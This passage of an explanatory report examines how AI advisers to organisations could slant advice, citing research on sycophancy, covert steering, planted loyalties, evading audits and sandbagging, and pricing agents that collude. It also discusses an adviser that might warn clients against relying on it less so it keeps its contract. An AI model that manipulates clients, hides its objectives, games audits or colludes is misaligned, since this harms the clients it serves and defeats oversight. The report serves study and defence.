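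People might also notice the process and stop it, perhaps with the help of honest warnings from AI advisers. Kulveit and colleagues doubt this, because losing influence in one area would make it harder to resist losing it in others. The strength of their reply depends on how fast the change is and who has access to good advice. It is also debatable whether the milder outcome would be a catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about living standards might accept less influence in return for greater wealth, while Kulveit and colleagues see losing influence as an enormous harm in itself.

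Their argument includes what they call "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over, sometimes before it can. A single client can check this part of the argument most easily. A company might cancel its graduate programme because of a forecast about what next year's adviser will be able to do. If the forecast proves too optimistic, the company will be short of trained people, and if its competitors believed the same forecast, there will be few to hire.

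## Can an adviser steer its client without the client noticing?

An organisation whose staff no longer practise their own judgement will find it hard to notice bias in its adviser's recommendations. In experiments, AI systems have steered people towards choices that served somebody else, and most of those people did not notice. But in nearly all of these experiments, researchers had instructed the system to steer them. The main exception is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which appears in widely used models without any such instruction.

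An adviser has hidden influence when it affects a client's decision in a way the client hasn't noticed and would object to. If a bank knows that the company supplying its adviser earns commission from one insurer, the bank can allow for that, so the influence isn't hidden. A sound argument that changes a director's mind isn't hidden influence either, because she would have no reason to object to it.

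### Where a slant could come from

Suppose a group of hospitals asks its adviser which of four companies should run its patient records. The adviser could decide the outcome without stating anything false. It could shortlist only three of the bids, or omit the fee for leaving a contract early. It could also describe the same event as "one outage in two years" or as "a failure that closed two emergency departments". Any adviser has to leave out most of what it knows, so the hospitals could not treat an omission as proof that something was wrong.

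The slant could have at least four causes.

| Cause | Options listed | Facts left out | How risks are framed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training that rewards pleasing the user | The bid the chief executive has praised comes first | Complaints from other hospitals that use it | Its problems sound manageable |
| The supplier's commercial interest | Bids from the supplier's business partners | A cheaper system that needs less AI | Changing supplier sounds dangerous |
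| An objective planted by an insider or attacker | One company always makes the shortlist | That company's security record | Its rivals' weaknesses get more detail |
| A goal the model acquired in training | Systems that give the adviser more to do | Ways to manage without the adviser | Human review appears only as a cause of delay |

The hospitals might receive the same report in all four cases, but the remedy would differ. They can reduce sycophancy themselves by not revealing which bid they prefer, and they can ask the supplier to disclose its partnerships. Finding a planted objective would require investigating the supplier. A goal that the model acquired in training may be unknown to everyone, including the supplier.

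### Training that rewards pleasing the user

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the models that gave them more and considered those models less biased. Training on such ratings will therefore tend to reinforce agreement. The review also cites a study that found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of medical and mathematical cases. In 14.7% of cases, the model abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one after the user disagreed.

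Making models more capable has not reliably fixed this. In an early set of tests, larger models repeated a user's preferred answer more often than smaller ones, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). The same survey of the research describes a comparison in which AI systems approved of users' actions in personal matters more often than human advisers did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical. Training models to be warm can also make them less accurate and more sycophantic, according to a *Nature* paper by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026).

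The evidence closest to business advice comes from *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on questions about companies' financial filings. When a user rejected a model's answer or proposed a wrong one, most models lost a small or moderate amount of accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 87% on one set of questions both before and after users insisted on wrong answers.

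The models did much worse when the researchers, instead of challenging them, added a description of the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that pointed away from the right answer. GPT-5.2 fell from 87% to 49%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 89% to 55%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 83% to 24%. All eight models scored 80% or above with neutral background text, so the extra text alone did not cause the drop. About three-quarters of GPT-5.2's wrong answers did not acknowledge that the user's preferences had affected them. When it got the preferences from a memory tool instead, its score was higher, at 79%, but 90% of its wrong answers did not acknowledge their influence.

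Zhao and colleagues work for Writer, which sells AI to companies. They wrote the preferences to contradict the right answers, and a real client's files would seldom be so misleading. But an adviser that had read years of emails and minutes would know far more about what its client wanted to hear. If a chief executive had argued for an acquisition in a dozen meetings, the adviser would know her preference before she asked the question. The researchers also had a second model remove the biased preferences before the first one answered. This raised GPT-5.2's score from 49% to 67%, still well short of 87%.

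Sycophancy leads clients to mistake agreement for an independent second opinion. It may seem less dangerous than the other causes because it pushes clients in the direction they were already going, but if the hospitals' chief executive prefers one bid and a superintelligent adviser apparently agrees, her board will probably stop looking for objections. A superintelligence would be better at finding the right answer, but also at working out which answer she wanted, perhaps from the wording of her question. Which of the two it reported would depend on what its training had rewarded.

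### The supplier's commercial interest

A supplier can make money from advice by favouring the products of companies that pay it. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users but only a little over 50 million consumer subscribers, and presents advertising inside answers as a natural way to earn money from the rest. The supplier can shape recommendations directly by writing the preference into the model's instructions.

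*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well this works with 2,012 regular e-book readers. Each chose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterwards they asked participants whether anything had been promoted and, if so, which books. In the last column, a participant who noticed nothing counts as zero.

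| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one | Average accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, near the top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, shown first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

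What the chatbot wrote about the sponsored books had a large effect, while putting them first made little difference. Labels and a warning did not significantly reduce the large effect, so disclosure may not solve the problem. When the chatbot had to hide its intent, its effect above the 20% expected by chance fell by about half. A supplier that wanted to avoid discovery would therefore have less influence.

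Readers also had little reason to resist, since most were willing to give up the book they had picked for a dollar. A hospital group buying a records system has much more at stake and would involve lawyers, doctors and a purchasing department. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books had been sponsored, only about 5% more of the participants in the persuasion groups gave up their book for the dollar. Most of those who had kept theirs apparently did not object to the influence once they knew about it, so it may not have been hidden influence in the strict sense for them.

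A client can sometimes defeat this kind of steering with a short request. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. Asking for a table, in about thirty tokens (words or parts of words), removed the effect in every model, though this remedy did not apply to harmful sponsored products. A table probably helps because the model has to set the options side by side, where a reader can see that the sponsored one costs more. It would help less if the adviser left out the fourth bid.

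An AI adviser could also benefit its supplier more subtly than by promoting a product, such as by recommending automation slightly too often, since clients that automate more work buy more AI. No third party would pay for the recommendation, so there would be no sponsorship to disclose. The US Federal Trade Commission considers promotional messages deceptive if they mislead consumers into thinking they are impartial, but it wrote that policy with advertisements in mind, and advice that generally favours AI does not look like an advertisement.

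### What happens when researchers tell a model to steer people

Books are a matter of taste, so it is hard to say that anyone chose wrongly. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, used choices with a right answer. They gave 233 people hypothetical financial and emotional dilemmas. Each financial dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product far beyond the person's needs. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI agent and rated them again.

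In the financial dilemmas, people who talked to an agent with a hidden objective switched to a harmful option in about 61% of cases, compared with 28% for a neutral agent. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%.) About 87% of the people the first agent had tried to mislead still described it as helpful. A third agent, which had the same kind of objective and a set of psychological tactics, was no more effective, at 60%, but 29% of its users mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% for the first agent.

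A much larger Google DeepMind study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. The researchers recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to discuss public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro. The model always had a covert goal. In one version the researchers told it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear. In the other they gave it the goal without telling it to use these techniques, and told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards slanted in the same direction, so the comparison measures what conversation adds to one-sided information.

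The finance task resembled a small business decision. People divided a hypothetical $1,000 between a stable fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a small bonus on their strategy. Those who had talked to the model were more likely than the card readers to reverse their original preference and to stake money. Changing the model's instructions made no significant difference. The effects were weaker for public policy and weakest for health, where the model without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards at strengthening people's existing views.

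In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers had asked for such techniques, and 8.8% did when they had not. But appeals to fear or guilt seemed to backfire, as people exposed to them were less likely to move in the model's direction. In both studies, the influence came mainly from the model's objective, and manipulative tactics added little. A client that scanned its adviser's reports for manipulative language could therefore miss most of the influence.

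A figure from another set of Google DeepMind tests is more alarming, but it is second-hand. DeepMind had published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a structured argument that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) states that DeepMind's decision-sabotage results show current models swaying people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. The claim appears in one sentence of an appendix, which does not name the models, describe the decisions, or give the share of people who would have chosen wrongly anyway. The figure can't be interpreted without that share. If 30% of people would have chosen wrongly unaided, a result of 35% would mean that the model had almost no effect.

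Until someone confirms the range and its conditions against DeepMind's own results, a client should not treat it as the rate at which an adviser could mislead its managers. Barrett and colleagues think the test measured persuasion more than stealth, and that time pressure or weak oversight could also explain the results. The distinction between persuasion and stealth matters less for a client than for DeepMind's argument, because a manager misled into a bad decision loses as much whether the adviser was persuasive or stealthy.

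### How persuasive AI has become

How much an adviser with a bad objective could achieve depends partly on how persuasive it is. In June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI beats even expert human persuaders in text conversations. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI that was trying to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again.

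Elite debaters, including four world champions, helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. They moved people by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and AI moved people 4.6 points further. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The tool did not significantly improve their results, and AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

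The coached debaters caught up with the AI only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Normally it sent replies of nearly 300 words in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The restriction cut checkable factual claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at spotting inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

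The effect extended to donations. Professional fundraisers and an AI each tried to get people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Most of the change in attitudes was temporary. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This should reassure a company's shareholders less than a political campaign's opponents, because a board has to stay persuaded only until it signs a contract, and an adviser that staff consult every day can repeat its case.

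These experiments used conversations between strangers about public policy, and the AI openly argued for one side. Directors know much more about their own company than most people know about a policy proposal, and knowledge seems to help a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. A superintelligent adviser would have a larger advantage in knowledge than the AI in these experiments, and might not depend on quantity at all if it could identify the one argument that would persuade a particular director. For current systems, the results at least suggest that limiting the length of a recommendation and allowing time to read it would be an easy precaution, although the client would also lose any useful information in the extra pages.

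### Objectives planted by insiders or attackers

If the adviser reads the web, someone other than the supplier could influence its advice without access to the model. A company that sells patient-records software could publish pages written to influence AI systems, and the hospitals' adviser might repeat their claims as its own conclusions. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tests whether altered web content can get AI search agents to endorse a product, a legal strategy or a professional adviser. It counts an answer as an endorsement even if the agent adds a generic caveat, such as advice to try the product first. This is sensible because clients are used to such caveats and tend to ignore them.

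An insider at the supplier could go further and train the model to favour one company or country, perhaps only in certain circumstances, such as when a contract was large. The supplier's security staff can find and read an instruction, but they cannot look up a trained loyalty, which exists only as a pattern in billions of numbers. Salvi, Sabour and Akbulut all gave their models an objective through instructions. Their experiments indicate how people would respond to a disloyal adviser, whatever made it disloyal, but they do not show how easily an insider could plant a lasting loyalty or how often an audit would find it.

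An auditor's two main sources of evidence are the supplier's records and the adviser's behaviour. The records include the training data, the instructions and the logs of who changed them. As Salvi and colleagues point out, auditing such systems is difficult without access to these records, which a client rarely has. To test the adviser's behaviour, an auditor could submit the hospitals' four bids, then submit them again with the companies' names exchanged. If the recommendation follows a name instead of the price and terms, the adviser is biased, whether because of a planted loyalty or merely a famous brand.

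Exchanging names works well if the auditor already suspects a particular company. Otherwise, if the hidden favourite could be any of 5,000 companies and the loyalty affected only one of 20 kinds of decision, the auditor would have 100,000 combinations to try. A computer could run that many tests, but the auditor might still not have thought of the condition that activates the loyalty, such as a particular lawyer's name in the contract.

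A capable adviser might also recognise that it is being audited. Barrett and colleagues criticise DeepMind's safety case because it does not prove that the model was not sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of its abilities). They also argue that behavioural tests alone cannot provide enough assurance where the possible harm is severe. The same reasoning applies to an audit for loyalties. A clean result is fairly reassuring if the model cannot tell tests from real work. A superintelligence probably could, so a clean result would be much weaker evidence, and the auditor would need evidence from the training records or from inside the model.

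### Goals the model acquired in training

Training can also produce a goal that nobody chose. A supplier cannot easily reward good advice, because the results may take years to appear, so it may reward something it can measure sooner, such as whether clients accept recommendations or renew their contracts. A model trained this way could learn to pursue acceptance or renewal for its own sake. It might then list options that clients usually approve, leave out facts that tend to start arguments and warn that any plan to use the adviser less is risky. Such a model would behave like a sycophantic one most of the time, but not when pleasing the client could mean losing the contract, for example if the directors wanted to hear that they could manage alone.

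Tests have found little sign of current models sabotaging work on their own initiative. The UK AI Security Institute gave several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, research tasks in which they could have undermined work on AI safety. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) reports no clear attempts. An automated grader flagged some runs, but people who reviewed a sample of them found only false alarms. The researchers had some success in making ordinary tasks resemble real use, but the sabotage scenarios were still distinguishable from it, so a model might have behaved well because it recognised the test. The scenarios also concerned research, where sabotage can mean breaking an experiment. Slanting a recommendation is subtler and harder for a grader to detect.

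### Does steering on instruction tell us anything about steering without it?

An obvious objection to the experiments is that they prove little about ordinary advisers. The researchers told a model to push people towards a bad choice, and it did. That doesn't mean a model is likely to do so without being told.

The objection is right about goals that a model acquires in training. The experiments measure only how much damage a model could do if it had such a goal. The best available evidence on whether current models have one is the UK institute's result, which is mostly reassuring. But the objection doesn't apply to commercial steering, where the supplier would give the instruction just as the researchers did. It is weak for planted objectives, because an insider or attacker would supply the motive, and it doesn't apply to sycophancy, which needs no instruction.

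One reply to the objection is that clients would probably not notice slight spontaneous steering, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that it does not happen. The drug company described earlier could discover its adviser's bias from a few dozen budgets, but that bias was large. Suppose the hospitals make 50 close decisions a year between a product from the supplier's partner and a rival product. An honest adviser would recommend the partner's product half the time, and a slightly slanted one would do so 55% of the time, which would change two or three decisions a year. The hospitals would need about 780 decisions, or nearly 16 years' worth, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test. If the adviser recommended the partner's product 70% of the time, they would need only about 47 decisions, or less than a year's worth.

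Even this assumes that the hospitals know an honest adviser would choose the partner half the time. In practice they would not know this, and a rate of 55% might mean that the partner's products had improved. An adviser much more capable than its client could also slant its advice only on the decisions the client was least able to assess, where a wrong recommendation would look like a reasonable judgement.

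This reply shows that one client's experience cannot settle whether an adviser is slanted, and that someone who could combine many clients' decisions would have a much better chance of finding out. It is not evidence that any adviser is slanted. With 1,000 clients like the hospitals, 780 decisions would accumulate in less than a week. The supplier is best placed to collect them but also has the commercial motive, so an outside auditor would need access to the same records.

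## What happens when competing organisations share one adviser?

If 1,000 hospital groups use the same adviser, an auditor who sees all their decisions may detect a slant that no single group could find. But a mistake by the adviser can also affect all 1,000 at once. Competitors that put similar questions to the same system may end up with the same strategy, and the supplier will have clients whose interests conflict. Researchers have measured shared errors in current models fairly thoroughly and have run good experiments on pricing, which is one kind of strategy. They have much less evidence on whether an AI supplier would favour one client over another.

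### Errors that many firms make together

Correlated errors are mistakes that several users or models make together because they share a source. Suppose each of ten retailers has a 5% chance of ordering far too little baby formula before a shortage. If they forecast independently, parents who find one shop empty can almost always go to another. If all ten follow one adviser that is wrong 5% of the time, there is a 5% chance that every shop runs out. Each retailer's forecasts are as accurate as before, so no board would see the problem in its own results.

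A stronger adviser would be wrong less often, but more retailers would probably use it. If ten shops shared an adviser that was wrong only 1% of the time, all ten would still run out in one shortage in a hundred. With ten independent forecasters, that would practically never happen.

### How a better adviser can make its clients worse off

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that it can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In the paper's main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own reviewers or use a more accurate algorithm, which gives both firms the same ranking. Under certain conditions, however accurate the reviewers are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms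 would choose even though they would hire better people on average if neither used it.

Suppose there are three applicants, one exceptional and two ordinary. A firm's own reviewers rank the exceptional applicant first 70% of the time and last otherwise. The shared adviser ranks her first 85% of the time and last otherwise. Each firm hires the highest-ranked applicant still available. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her.

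| The firm uses | Its rival uses its own reviewers | Its rival uses the adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reviewers | 45.5% | 40.3% |
| The adviser | 55.3% | 42.5% |

A firm does better with the adviser whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 42.5% chance of hiring the candidate, compared with 45.5% if both had used their own reviewers. When they use their own reviewers, the second firm often notices her after the first has missed her, so one of them hires her 91% of the time. When both use the adviser, they both miss her whenever it does, and the figure falls to 85%. Managers at either firm could check the adviser's record, find that it was better than their reviewers, and still not discover the loss.

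The effect of sharing an algorithm may be small. In one case that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average payoff was 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another, total value fell by about 4%. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studies a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

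The loss also disappears if the adviser is accurate enough. In the example, firms gain from sharing an adviser once it finds the exceptional applicant more than 91% of the time. A superintelligent adviser might well exceed that rate, unless success in the job depends heavily on things that nobody can predict.

### Do different suppliers' models make different mistakes?

Buying from a second supplier would help most if the two models were wrong on different questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, each with three wrong answers, pairs of models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Sharing a developer raised this agreement by only about two percentage points, and by about seven in a second dataset that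 covered more models.

In one study, more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. This suggests that several superintelligent advisers might not catch one another's mistakes, although the models in the study were much weaker. Some of this similarity may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

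Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of them were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the figure does not measure how many were wrongly excluded.

Forecasts show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research, so the comparison is rough. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event that surprises everyone makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

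Polling many models does not necessarily solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote could not identify which one.

A second supplier can still be worth paying for. Suppose two advisers are each wrong 5% of the time, and the client acts only when they agree. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of questions. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, both would be wrong on about 2.6%, which is about half the error rate of one adviser but ten times what the client might have expected. Evidence from software fits this pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research in which combining models improved reliability by less than half as much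 as independence would predict, and the choice of models mattered a great deal.

The supplier's name is a poor guide to choosing a second adviser. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that an auditor from a different model family shared no fewer errors with the original model than one from the same family. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points in the arrangement with the least overlap in errors and by 3 in the one with the most, though the experiment covered only six arrangements. A client would do better to test both advisers on its own past decisions, count how often both get the same decision wrong, and repeat the test whenever a supplier updates its model.

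### Do competitors end up with the same strategy?

Two coffee chains might ask the same adviser where to open their next shop. If the adviser recommends the same corner to both, the advice is right for either chain alone but wrong if both follow it. A more accurate analysis of the site would not help, because the adviser has made no error about the corner.

Evidence that models converge comes mainly from their writing. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites the "Artificial Hivemind" study, which found that different models gave very similar answers to open-ended questions. Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did. The idea that companies' strategies will converge in the same way is conjecture. Real clients would give the adviser different records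 and goals, and a superintelligent adviser might anticipate that the rival chain was asking the same question. Kim and colleagues also describe a theoretical model by Manish Raghavan in which a firm can gain by using a different language model from its competitors, even a less accurate one.

### Pricing agents that nobody told to collude

The evidence for convergence on high prices is much better. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, simulated a market in which two AI agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. When the researchers ran the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, final prices averaged 1.79, whereas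 ordinary competition would have led to 1.47 and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged 1.92.

In earlier runs with GPT-4, agents tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices for several rounds, which makes undercutting less profitable. Some agents warned against price wars in their written plans. When the researchers added such a warning to an agent's plans, the agent set higher prices, so these warnings were at least part of the reason prices were high. Small changes to the instructions also affected prices. Agents charged less when told that a lower price usually sells more, but they still charged more than competitive firms would.

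In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the sellers differ. They used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and made agents "patient" by telling them to maximise long-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
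| Two patient agents, one using a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results suggest that a common supplier could raise prices without intending to. If it gave every client the same market data and default goals, it would remove differences that had kept prices down. A market with many sellers would be safer, at least with current models.

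How a firm sets up its pricing agent also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market with identical products, where most ordinary pricing algorithms end up charging close to cost. Language-model agents that set a price every round using a full history, including their rival's prices, could keep prices high. Agents that worked from summaries and revised their pricing only periodically moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. An auditor who examined only the model and its instructions could therefore miss the cause of high prices.

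All of this evidence comes from simulations. Keppo and colleagues say that firms have used language models for pricing too recently for researchers to study real markets at scale. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a report by Andon Labs that Claude Opus 4.6 colluded openly in another simulation, Vending-Bench, where it ran a business and proposed common prices to its rivals.

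Having a manager approve each price would do little to prevent this, because her firm benefits from the high price and its customers pay it. A superintelligent adviser would probably find the profitable price sooner. It might also be better at obeying an instruction to compete. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion.

### What competition authorities have done

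American authorities have so far concentrated on software that pools competitors' confidential data. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, accusing it of using landlords' private information to align what they charged. Under the settlement, which Glad describes in the May 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*, RealPage may use only rental data at least 12 months old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. It did not have to pay damages or admit wrongdoing (Rico, Associated Press, 2025). A federal judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (Mealey's, 2026) reports a later consent judgment that covers one of the landlords.

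Courts have disagreed about similar software. In December 2024 a court in Seattle allowed a price-fixing claim over Yardi's rental software to proceed. Other courts dismissed two cases about hotel software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the hotels. Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, said such cases depend on whether competitors had an agreement. He thinks a language model could link the members of a cartel if rival firms gave it confidential data and knew it would use that data to advise the others. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the courts have not yet tested criminal liability for using pricing algorithms.

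The RealPage restrictions would not have stopped the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiment. Those agents used only prices that a competitor could observe, not confidential data about their rivals, and nobody had agreed to anything.

### Conflict rules for human advisers

Human advisers often serve competitors too. American lawyers generally may not act against a current client unless both clients give informed consent, and one lawyer's conflict usually counts as a conflict for the whole firm. Management consultants need no licence, so their duties come mostly from their contracts and, in government work, from rules on disclosing conflicts.

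The consultancy McKinsey advised Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, while also working for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such drugs. The US government alleged that McKinsey had assigned consultants to projects for both at the same time without telling the FDA, according to Legal Newsline. In December 2024 McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to resolve federal criminal and civil investigations. According to the Department of Justice, over $323 million of this settled civil claims that McKinsey had failed to disclose the conflict and that its advice to Purdue had led federal health programmes to pay for medically unnecessary prescriptions.

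Prosecutors charged McKinsey with conspiring to misbrand a drug and with obstruction of justice, Courthouse News reports. They agreed to defer the prosecution, which normally means they drop the charges if the company keeps to agreed terms. CBS News' *McKinsey agrees to $650 million settlement with feds over opioids work* reports that a former senior partner agreed to plead guilty to obstruction, and that McKinsey had already agreed since 2021 to pay state and local governments about $765 million.

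The settlement resolved the conflict-of-interest claim without a trial, and it does not show that McKinsey's advice to the FDA was biased. But an undisclosed conflict harms the client even if the advice is sound, because the client cannot decide whether to accept the risk. A company that hires an AI adviser may not know which of its competitors, customers or regulators use the same one.

### What can a supplier keep separate?

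A consultancy can assign different teams to rival clients and forbid the teams to discuss their work. An AI supplier whose model serves both a drug company and its regulator has in effect assigned the same consultant to both, because every client uses the same weights, the billions of numbers set during training.

If the supplier never trains on clients' material and keeps their records apart, a model shared by competitors starts work for each client with no information from the others. In this respect it could be safer than a human consultant, who cannot forget what she learned from a competitor. But even with these safeguards, every client is exposed to the same errors and biases, because they all use the same weights.

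An adviser might also pass a client's plans to a competitor through shared client data, though this risk is still conjecture. The supplier might train its next model on clients' questions or store their documents in a common database, and its engineers might move from one client to a rival. Glad said that most AI providers' published terms allow them to train on users' inputs by default. Fish and colleagues ran their agents under terms that excluded the agents' queries from training, and left open whether training could otherwise become an indirect channel between competing agents.

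A client could test for leaks by placing a distinctive false fact in its records and checking whether the adviser ever repeats it to an outsider. This test would work less well with a superintelligent adviser, which could use a secret without repeating it. For example, the adviser might tell a rival to cut prices the week before the client launched a product.

Separation also prevents the adviser from solving the coffee chains' problem. Telling one chain to avoid the corner because the other had chosen it would reveal a competitor's plans. If both chains relied on the adviser to divide up the locations, they could be sharing out the market, which competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to do.

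### Investors who own the clients

The services companies that OpenAI and Anthropic founded with investment firms add a conflict of interest, because private-equity firms own many businesses that might hire these companies. An investor with a stake in both a chain of clinics and the services company would profit if the clinics bought more AI than they needed. If a competing chain hired the same services company, the first chain's investor would partly own a firm whose engineers learned the competitor's costs and plans.

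The ownership is publicly known, but any harm from it is conjecture, and contracts may already restrict what investors can see. Before signing, a client could ask which of its competitors the investors own, which engineers have worked for those competitors, and who can read its records. McKinsey holds a stake in OpenAI's venture, so its clients have a similar reason to ask about its interests when it recommends an AI supplier.

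## How can people check advice they could not have produced?

Asking a supplier about its investors and other clients can reveal why its adviser might be biased, but not whether a particular recommendation is right. To find that out, people who know less than the adviser have to check its work. This is easy for some kinds of advice, and nobody knows how to do it for others. Most business decisions fall in between, and researchers have tested methods for checking advice of this kind mainly on questions about stories, puzzles and mathematics.

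### When checking is easier than producing

Some answers are easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes patience, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and see that they do. The same is true of mathematical proofs, and a simple program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. An accountant can match each entry in a reconciled account to a line on the bank statement, even if a colleague took a week to find a missing £412. The adviser's honesty hardly matters in these cases, because a false answer would fail the check.

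Even a good check covers only what it tests. A reconciled account shows that the books match the bank statement, but the invoices behind the payments could still be fake.

Suppose an adviser tells a carmaker to stop making hybrids and spend the next ten years on battery cars. No calculation can confirm the advice. Most of the directors will have left by the time the results are known, the results will depend partly on the oil price and on what competitors do, and the carmaker will never see how the rejected strategy would have turned out.

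Scalable oversight means methods that let judges supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Many of these methods try to break a question like the carmaker's into smaller ones whose answers people can check. Most of the research is about training, where the judge's verdicts become the reward that shapes the next version of a model. A client would instead use the methods to assess individual recommendations.

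### Splitting a recommendation into claims

If the adviser recommends that the carmaker buy a battery supplier, the directors can ask for every claim the recommendation depends on. Some will be easy to check. An engineer can visit the plant to see whether it has spare capacity, and a lawyer can look up when the main patent expires. Nobody can check a claim that battery prices will fall by 40% in five years, but the directors can ask whether the purchase would still make sense if prices fell by only 20%. Someone also has to check that the conclusion follows from the claims.

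A recommendation can be much less certain than any of the claims it depends on. If it needs ten claims to be true, and each independently has a 95% chance, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each has a 99% chance, the combined chance is about 90%. A director who finds every claim plausible may therefore still be far too confident in the recommendation.

This method relies on the adviser to list the claims. If the adviser leaves out that the battery supplier's largest customer is building its own plant, the directors could verify everything on the list and still make a bad purchase. A very capable adviser could also produce an argument with thousands of steps, one of them wrong, and the client might be unable to find the error.

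### Debate between two AI systems

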